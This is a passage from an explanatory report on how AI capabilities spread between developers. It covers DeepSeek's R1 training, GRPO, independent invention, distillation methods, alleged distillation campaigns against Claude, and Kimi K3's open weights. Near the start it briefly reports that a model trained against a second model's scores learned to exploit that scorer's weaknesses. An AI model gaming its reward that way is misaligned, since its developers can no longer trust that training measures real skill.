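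One difficulty was deciding what to reward. Guo and colleagues tried scoring each step of the model's reasoning, but they found it hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one was correct. When a second model did the scoring, the first learned to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. They also tried searching through possible continuations, as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo searches through possible moves. Language allows far more continuations than a board game does, and the search did not scale. They succeeded with simple rules. They rewarded the model when a mathematics answer matched the known solution or a program passed its tests, and gave a further reward when the model laid out its reasoning in the required format.

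Model size mattered too. In early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights wrote longer answers as training went on, but began to repeat themselves and made no real progress on the exam. The team saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion weights or more. A follower that could train only the small models might have wrongly concluded that the approach did not work.

DeepSeek already had a training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had published earlier in 2024. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and the algorithm compares the reward for each answer with the rewards for the rest of the group:

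A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for one answer, and A, the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages answers like it. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An older algorithm, PPO, typically needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well the first is doing. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and compute.

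The final training of DeepSeek's R1 was cheap by the standards of the field, using 512 chips for about 12 days and costing roughly $294,000, including some data preparation. That figure excludes the cost of the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and of earlier experiments. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, which was 130 days after the o1 announcement, so the final training took less than a tenth of that time.

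Moonshot AI presented a reasoning model on the same day, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of an online course on training language models. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that the model matched o1 and that earlier published work on the approach had not produced competitive results. They too used neither step-by-step scoring nor AlphaGo-style search. Moonshot published a detailed report but did not release the weights, so other developers could learn from the method without having the model.

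Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had a working reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so all of these lags would be longer if we counted from the original discovery.

The episode looks much like Kroeber's stimulus diffusion. Like Sequoyah, DeepSeek and Moonshot knew what was possible but had to work out most of the details themselves. But OpenAI revealed more than the basic idea, since it named reinforcement learning and showed that using more of it kept improving results.

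Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek's model may also have gained knowledge indirectly from OpenAI's models, because the web pages in its training data contained many answers those models had written. To check whether their method depended on this, they applied it to a small mathematics model that Alibaba, another Chinese company, had released in August 2024, before o1. The model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, while a version trained in the conventional way scored 7.9%. The method therefore works on a model that had no published o1 answers to learn from. The test doesn't show how much OpenAI's text contributed to R1's far higher score.

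DeepSeek might have reached R1 without the announcement, only later. It had GRPO before o1 appeared, and many laboratories wanted to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an investor's podcast, calls this combination a "holy grail" for the field.

### Independent invention

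Repeated inventions like the telephone, one of Malinowski's examples, were far from rare. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including the discovery of oxygen. They argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once a culture has all the parts needed to make it. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because others dropped the problem when they heard someone had solved it.

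Lists like these can exaggerate how often people make the same discovery independently, because the more broadly we describe a discovery, the more people will seem to have made it. Separate discoverers may also share a source. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection without learning it from each other, but both said Thomas Malthus's essay on population had prompted the idea.

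AI developers train on many of the same web pages, often use the same makes of chip, start from the same published designs and test their models on the same benchmarks. When a new chip makes a larger experiment affordable, it becomes affordable for several developers at once. We should therefore expect independent invention to be common, and it will be hard to tell whether similar methods were invented independently or came from a common source.

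We should expect independent invention to be fast when many developers are working on the same problem. Suppose k rivals work separately, each would need m more months on average after the leader succeeds, and each one's chance of success stays the same from month to month. The average wait until one of them succeeds is m/k. With five rivals who would each need 30 months on average, that is six months, even though none of them has learned anything from the leader. A short lag before the second success is therefore weak evidence of diffusion.

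The timing of the rest of the group is more informative. In the same example, the last of the five would succeed after 68 months on average. If several rivals catch up within months of an announcement, as happened after o1, independent luck is a poor explanation. Either the rivals all learned something from the leader or they were all waiting for the same precondition.

Cottier made a similar estimate for GPT-3. He thought that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have either built an equally capable model or discovered the scaling laws behind it within about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. But he thought multiple discovery played little part in what actually happened, because OpenAI did publish and other developers read the papers. Merton described this kind of interrupted discovery.

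Followers also produce original work. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with GRPO and with multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to run by compressing what it stores about earlier text. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* introduces MuonClip, which prevents a kind of instability in training by modifying an existing algorithm for adjusting a model's weights. A later Moonshot model has what the company calls an "agent swarm". Willison (2026) explains in *Kimi K2.5* that Moonshot trained the model to break a task into parts that several agents can work on at once.

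These examples show that followers can invent things, but they are cases of independent invention only if another developer had the same idea. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may already have had similar methods, but they don't publish enough for outsiders to know. The best candidate is the overlap between R1 and Kimi k1.5, whose developers reported at almost the same time that a simple form of reinforcement learning was enough and that the more elaborate techniques were unnecessary. Neither developer could have learned this from the other's finished report, but they shared a stimulus and years of earlier papers, and their researchers may have talked to one another.

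### What followers still spend on research

If followers could learn from the leaders exactly what works, they would need few experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of that spending went on the final training of released models, and compares the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

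| Developer and period | Research compute | Share for final training | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $189 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $109 million |

The rest covers experiments, generating training data and training models that the company never releases. All three developers used most of their research compute for this work, so the two followers also needed substantial compute of their own to arrive at their methods.

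Denain and Wu reasoned that a follower should need less exploration than a leader and so should devote a larger share to final training. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai hardly does. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without the final training of its video models, though that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the uncertainties are large.

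The share may also be the wrong measure, because a follower that saves money by learning from others can spend it on its own experiments, and its share for final training would then stay the same. In absolute terms, OpenAI's remainder was about 24 times Z.ai's and 41 times MiniMax's. Some of that gap may reflect what the followers learned from the leaders, and some reflects OpenAI's greater ambitions, but the figures don't show how much is due to each.

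A follower also needs time. Epoch AI points out that a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep working in the meantime.

### Secrecy and automated research

In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models would publish less on average than they had in the previous three years. OpenAI's announcements fit the forecast. It published the design and settings of GPT-3 in 2020, but its announcement of o1 in 2024 included neither.

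DeepSeek and Moonshot have filled part of the gap by describing their methods in detail. The leaders can read those papers too, and Epoch AI notes that they still follow the academic literature, so a leader that publishes nothing can keep learning from everyone else. Secrecy also forces developers to repeat one another's work, so it should lead to more independent invention, much of which the public will never hear about.

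AI systems that carry out research could make this repetition cheaper, but Cottier's estimates suggest the savings would be limited, at least for older projects. Compute for a typical GPT-3-like model cost about 16 times as much as the salaries of the people who built it. If AI had done all of their work for free, the total cost would have fallen by about 6%. Cottier's range for the ratio, from 3 to 81, gives savings from 25% down to 1%.

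That calculation probably understates the effect. Expertise was the second-largest barrier because few people had it, and salaries do not reflect that scarcity. AI that supplied the expertise would let more developers attempt the work. It might also choose better experiments, which would save compute as well as labour.

In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that leading companies' gains from using AI in their own research were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Models have improved considerably since then. Epoch AI also expected the leaders to gain the most, because they can run more copies of the best models. AI could therefore make rediscovery easier for every developer while the followers still fall further behind.

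An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would give AI agents an announcement like OpenAI's for o1, a suitable base model and a fixed budget, and record how much compute the agents needed to find a working method. The discovery would have to be more recent than the agents' training data. Researchers could not use o1 itself, because current models have probably learned about DeepSeek's solution in training.

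## How distillation transfers capabilities

A developer that learns a method from a paper still has to carry out the training and work out whatever the paper omitted. Distillation gives it examples of a trained model's outputs. The Germans who owned Chinese porcelain could not use it to make more, but a developer with enough answers from a rival's model can train a student model on them without knowing how the rival trained that model.

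Engineers use the word "distillation" for several procedures. They pass on different amounts of information and need different kinds of access to the teacher.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way for developers to make their own models cheaper to run. Averaging the predictions of several models usually gives better answers than relying on one, but the developer then has to run them all for every user. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained one small model to imitate the whole group, extending earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators.

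Their method uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong answers. A model that recognises a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. A person's label records only that the photograph shows a car, while the teacher's probabilities also record what else the car resembles.

The teacher first gives each possible answer a score, z. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

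qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose the scores are 10 for car, 5 for garbage truck and 1 for carrot. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.01%, so the wrong answers have almost no effect on the student. At a temperature of 5, they are about 65%, 24% and 11%. The order is the same, but the student gets a clear signal that the car looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot.

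The student calculates its own probabilities at the same temperature. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the two sets:

C = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for an answer and qᵢ is the student's. C is smallest when the two sets match. If the correct labels are available, the developer can also train the student on those:

L = (1 − w) × T² × C(teacher) + w × C(labels)

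Hinton and colleagues got the best results when w, the weight on the labels, was fairly small. The factor T² offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which weakens the teacher's influence on the student's parameters by roughly that amount. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the probabilities the large one assigned to each digit, it made 74.

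In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training set. The student at first misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mainly because it had learned that threes were very rare. The researchers corrected the one number responsible, choosing the value that gave the best test results, and the student then misread only 14. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits, some of which looked slightly like a 3. A student can therefore learn an ability that none of its training examples directly shows.

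The same method works for language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and score every token in their vocabulary before choosing one. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes three small models that learned to match the scores of a teacher with 8 billion weights. Training the student with 1.5 billion weights took about half as much compute as training EuroLLM-1.7B and a seventh as much as training SmolLM2-1.7B, both models of similar size.

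But that comparison leaves out the teacher. Recording its scores took nearly twice as much compute as training this student, and training the teacher took about 46 times as much. The Apertus team could spread the compute for the scores across three students. With only one student, it would have used more compute than EuroLLM's developers did. Distillation takes the least compute for a developer that already has a teacher or can use one that somebody else trained.

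### Training on the teacher's answers

A rival developer usually cannot use Hinton's form, because it requires the probabilities of all the words the model could have chosen. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models do not give customers this information. Customers see the words the model chose, without those probabilities.

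Most current discussion of distillation concerns a simpler procedure. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described it as a way to generate training data. The developer writes a large set of prompts, collects the teacher's answers and discards the bad ones, for example by checking mathematical results or running programs. It then trains the student to write the remaining answers itself, by reducing

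L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gives to that token after seeing the prompt and the answer so far.

If the developer repeatedly collected the teacher's answers to the same prompt, the frequency of each answer would approach the teacher's probability for it, but unlikely answers would take a very long time to appear. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a teacher that assigns a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3. A developer that could see only sampled answers would need about a million of them to see a 3 once.

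Long answers partly make up for this. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, each prompt gives the student hundreds or thousands of tokens to learn from. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and worked solutions from three commercial models:

| Training for the student | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
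|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The reasoning made a very large difference on the school problems. But a starting score below 1% probably understates what the student already knew, so it may have learned more about setting out its working than about new mathematics. On the harder problems, the solutions added only one to five points to the student's gain from final answers.

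Developers can make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. Google stopped showing customers Gemini's reasoning, which Interconnects attributes to fear of distillation. Hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection. *The Distillation Game* found that summaries of the reasoning still helped the student model, though less than the full text did.

### Using the teacher as a grader

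A teacher can also score the student's work. DeepSeek used simple rules to reward R1 for correct mathematics and working programs, but no simple rule can distinguish a good essay from a bad one. A developer can instead have the student write several essays and the teacher score each against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to write essays like the high-scoring ones.

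Using an outside model to grade every attempt during reinforcement learning takes a great many queries. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al.) describes training R1-Zero, a preliminary version of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Training took 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. A developer that wanted an outside model to grade them all would have to send one request per answer during the training run.

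It would be cheaper to have the teacher mark a limited set of answers and then train a separate model to predict its marks. DeepSeek trained such a model for R1 on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by its own V3 model. V3 compared each pair four times, making at least 264,000 judgements in total. The student can learn to exploit mistakes in a model's marks, so DeepSeek used these marks as rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training.

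| Form | What the teacher supplies | What the student's developer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | A probability for every possible next token | Access to those probabilities, and compute to train the student |
| Training on answers | Text, sometimes with reasoning | Good prompts, a way to remove bad answers, and compute to train the student |
| Teacher as grader | Scores or comparisons | A student that can already make useful attempts, and a working system for reinforcement learning |

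None of these forms of distillation gives the developer the teacher's weights, its training data or the experiments behind it. The developer also chooses what to copy, so it can leave out the teacher's refusals.

### How much R1's students learned

The best public measurements come from *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes distilling R1 into several open-weight models made by other companies. DeepSeek generated 800,000 examples, most of them with R1, and trained these student models to reproduce the examples, without using reinforcement learning. The table below compares the students built on Alibaba's Qwen models with a Qwen model that had reinforcement learning but no distillation.

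| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

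The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, the mathematics exam, but much lower on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. A small model can apparently learn from examples how to work through a mathematics problem, but it can store fewer facts about chemistry or biology than a larger model.

The student's earlier training also matters. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights. This model is more than twice the size of the Qwen student, but it scored slightly lower on AIME (70.0%) and only slightly higher on GPQA (65.2%).

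A model with 32 billion weights scored nearly 26 points higher on AIME when distilled from R1 than when trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Distillation was also much cheaper for the student's developer, but R1 had to be trained first. R1-Zero had learned to reason without such a teacher, and reinforcement learning alone raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Epoch AI used these results, among others, to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Without distillation, a model would need several times as much initial training to reach the same score on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. This difference suggests that the saving depends heavily on which abilities the developer wants to copy. Epoch AI guessed that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in compute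 but not close it.

The evidence for the broader estimate is thin. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with about a sixth of their training data, but distillation was only one of the techniques behind that result. Epoch AI also points to the "mini" models that OpenAI distils from its larger ones. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

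Epoch AI says the models distilled from R1 were trained on R1's full output probabilities, but DeepSeek mentions only training them on text R1 generated. If DeepSeek's account is complete, the results are more relevant to rivals, who can also buy generated text. The results probably still overstate what a rival could get from a company that hides its model's reasoning, because the distilled models were trained on R1's full reasoning.

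### The alleged campaigns

In January 2025, soon after R1's release, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's model to train its own (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models despite the company's restrictions.

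Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a June 10, 2026 letter to the leaders of the Senate banking committee. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the accused unit as Alibaba's Qwen laboratory.

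| Company accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |
| Alibaba | About 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

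The Alibaba figure covers April 22 to June 5, 2026, and averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, treats the counts as lower bounds that nobody outside Anthropic has verified, and notes that they cover different periods.

Anthropic said it had traced the first three campaigns through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It linked some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and Anthropic said MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

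If these records are accurate, they show what the companies collected from Claude, but not how they used it. A company may discard much of what it collects or use it only for experiments. To find out how much Claude's answers improved a particular model, we would need the developer's training records or a comparison with a version trained without those answers.

In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data held 20 billion tokens, and he thought that adding ten times as much would be reasonable, so this quantity could meaningfully improve a model. The same assumption gives about 290 to 720 billion tokens for Alibaba's alleged exchanges. These totals may be too high, because an agent often sends the same material back to the model at each step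 of a task.

Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude to have a negligible effect on its next large model. That is plausible for general ability, but they might matter more for a narrow skill. Using his estimate of tokens per exchange, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, while Epoch AI estimates that the examples used to distil R1 contained about 4 billion. If DeepSeek used Claude only as a grader, 150,000 judgements would cover less than 3% of a reinforcement learning run as long as R1-Zero's, but would equal more than half the number used to train the model that marked R1's answers.

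### The joint advisory

US officials went further than the companies had. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models, extracting billions of tokens from them since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and said it greatly reduced the time and money needed to train a frontier model.

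Some of the details cannot be right. The agencies said that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The list also includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Only two of the 12, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were certainly available before R1 came out.

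DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. That would explain some of the names on the list, such as Claude 3.7, which came out in February, but not GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the period the agencies gave. Either the period or part of the list must be wrong. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models, but most of the models on this list cannot have contributed to the first version of R1.

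DeepSeek's own account is also limited. *DeepSeek-R1* states that DeepSeek did not intentionally add answers from OpenAI's models during the last phase of V3's initial training, but this statement doesn't cover the later stages, in which developers most often use a teacher's answers.

The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so it is harder to tell how much of the alleged activity broke any rule.

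China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

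Chinese developers' own publications confirm part of the American account. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that the government encouraged it to make AI cheaper for manufacturers (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). The government documents did not tell companies to distil American models.

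In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and trained a large Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of compute like the method because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

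These cases are good evidence of distillation because the researchers described it themselves. We can infer little from them about the companies' best models, since published projects tend to be small and companies have good reasons not to disclose larger ones.

### How much distillation contributes

The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the six companies' work. However, a company can send millions of requests and still make most of its progress by other means. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

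The main technical argument against the agencies' view is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn from its own attempts. Lambert explains in Interconnects that producing those attempts takes most of the compute, and that another model's answers cannot replace them. A developer must also build practice tasks and reliable ways to check the results. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories do this very well.

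Using another model's answers is also difficult to do well. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, for reasons that are hard to predict. He concluded that distillation from Claude was probably not crucial to the Chinese laboratories' later stages of training. Fedasiuk likewise attributes R1's advance mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

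CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that this account separates distillation from reinforcement learning too sharply. A model that has first learned from a teacher's examples can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it learns more from them. The developer can then use the improved model to produce better training data for the next one.

DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO, shows why. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the group's average, and the model learns nothing from that question. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of the 16 is right is

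1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

If a model has a 0.1% chance of answering a question correctly on each of 16 attempts, only about 1.6% of questions will produce a correct answer to learn from. If a teacher's examples raise that chance to 5%, about 56% will. Distillation could make later training far more productive, even if distillation itself contributed only a small part of the final model's skill.

A teacher's worked solutions help much less when the model can already solve some problems. R1-Zero's base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems before any reinforcement learning. If its chance of success were the same on every question, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would have included at least one correct answer. The chance varies between questions, though, and some of the base model's early ability may have come from OpenAI answers on the web. Still, DeepSeek did not need a teacher's worked solutions to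 get started on mathematics.

Distillation should therefore help most with tasks that a model almost never completes on its own. Long coding tasks that require many correct steps are a likely example, and they were among the alleged targets of the campaigns against Claude. Distillation also helps small models much more than large ones, as the comparison at 32 billion weights showed. In that comparison, the teacher was DeepSeek's own model, so a developer that makes good small models by distillation has not necessarily copied a rival.

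The timing of China's progress does not settle the dispute. SCSP gives approximate scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns Anthropic counted, and the gap grew while, according to the agencies, distillation was widespread. But American companies were also spending much more on compute, and without distillation the gap might have grown faster. SCSP itself warns against inferring a cause from the narrowing.

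Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers and described distillation as essential to the rise of Chinese AI, but judged its role "not decisive". Both could be true if distillation saves developers time at many points without supplying the most important advances. He cites a test led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which one of Alibaba's models called itself Claude and DeepSeek's V3 said that OpenAI had made it. This is weak evidence of distillation, because both models could have learned those names from the web.

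The available evidence suggests that distillation is a valuable shortcut, especially for small models and new skills, but that the agencies overstated its role in the strongest Chinese models. A controlled comparison could change that view. Researchers would train two copies of a large model with the same total budget, including the price of the teacher's answers. They would train one copy on those answers before reinforcement learning, and spend that money on more reinforcement learning for the other.

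A student model can surpass its teacher, because its developer can keep training it. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A follower could in principle overtake a rival in the same way, but it would need its own data, compute and research.

If American companies managed to cut off their Chinese rivals, those rivals could pay experts to write worked solutions, or distill a capable model whose weights are public. With public weights, they could also use Hinton's original method, because anyone who runs the model can record the probability it assigns to every possible next token.

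## What publishing weights passes on

Publishing a model's weights is the most complete form of diffusion available to AI developers, because others can use the model without rebuilding it from a paper or imitating its answers. But much of what went into the model stays with its developer.

The main example from 2026 is Kimi K3, made by Moonshot AI. The company launched it on July 16 through its own apps and paid service, and released the weights on July 27. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It was nevertheless by far the largest open-weight model at the time, almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

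### What the download contains

K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights. Nearly all of its layers contain 896 small networks, called experts, and use only 16 of them for each token. K3 therefore uses about 104 billion weights per token, according to Moonshot AI's official description of the model, *Kimi K3*. The computer still has to hold all 2.8 trillion, because the next token may need different experts. The files total 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of the release.

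People who have the weights can study the model in ways that a paying customer cannot. They can record its internal activity, as Gorbett and colleagues did with their probes, or change some of the weights and see how the answers change.

Moonshot also published a 47-page technical report and some of the software it had used for training. Its release announcement, *Kimi K3开放日*, lists a library for communication between chips, a faster program for one of K3's main calculations, and a system for running sandboxes. Sandboxes are isolated computers in which an agent can practise installing software, editing files and running tests.

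Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights but not its training data. It described how it collected the data, but nobody else can reproduce K3 from scratch without the data itself, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Moonshot also did not fully publish its training process or its reward models, which score the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to the Chinese journalist 许 (2026) in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*. The same article reports that Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes during training and testing, from about 1.5 million templates with different software installed. K3's weights reflect what it learned from practice in these sandboxes, but a downloader cannot recover the tasks from the weights.

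Weights also leave out most of a project's history. According to the study notes *Kimi K3* by Diogenes / Oratis, Moonshot trained nine specialised versions of K3 with reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one model. Someone who examined only the final weights would not learn this, or which designs Moonshot had tried and dropped. The technical report fills in some of the gaps. For example, Moonshot tried starting K3's image-processing part from an existing image model, and found that this made training less stable than starting from nothing.

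A report without the weights is much less useful to most people. One programming project, also called *Kimi K3*, implements the architecture and training methods from Moonshot's report. On a laptop, it can train a model with 20 million weights, about 1/139,000 as many as Moonshot's model has. The project does not cover training on a large cluster of computers.

### Running, retraining and merging

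K3 is free to download but expensive to run. vLLM, a group that makes open-source software for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips in its guide *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). K3 needs at least 16 chips if they are Nvidia's B200s. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips, which it priced at $64 an hour in total, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. Many companies and some universities could pay that, but very few individuals could.

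Training K3 further takes much more memory if the developer adjusts every weight. A common method stores about 16 bytes per weight during training, for the weight itself and how it should change. For K3 that comes to about 44 terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than 550 H100s.

A cheaper method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is a square table of weights with d rows and d columns, the corrected table is

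W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. K3's main internal width is 7,168, so a square table of that width holds about 51 million numbers. With r set to 16, the correction needs only about 229,000, less than 0.5% as many. The developer still needs enough chips to hold the rest of the model.

Outsiders can also build additions that depend on K3's internals. The company Inferact trained a small model to predict K3's next few tokens from K3's intermediate calculations. K3 then checks those predictions in a single pass. In vLLM's test on 16 chips, this raised the speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Ordinary customers of Moonshot's service never see the intermediate calculations, so they could not have trained the same addition.

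Merging combines two models that descend from the same original. If W₀ is the original set of weights, and W₁ and W₂ are the sets that two developers reached by training it further, the merged model is

W = W₀ + a(W₁ − W₀) + b(W₂ − W₀)

The numbers a and b control how much of each change to keep. If one developer has improved K3's Korean and another its legal drafting, a third can try to combine both improvements without repeating their training. The result may be worse than either model if the changes interfere with each other. Merging generally fails for models with separate origins, because a given weight doesn't play the same role in both.

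### Using an open model as a teacher

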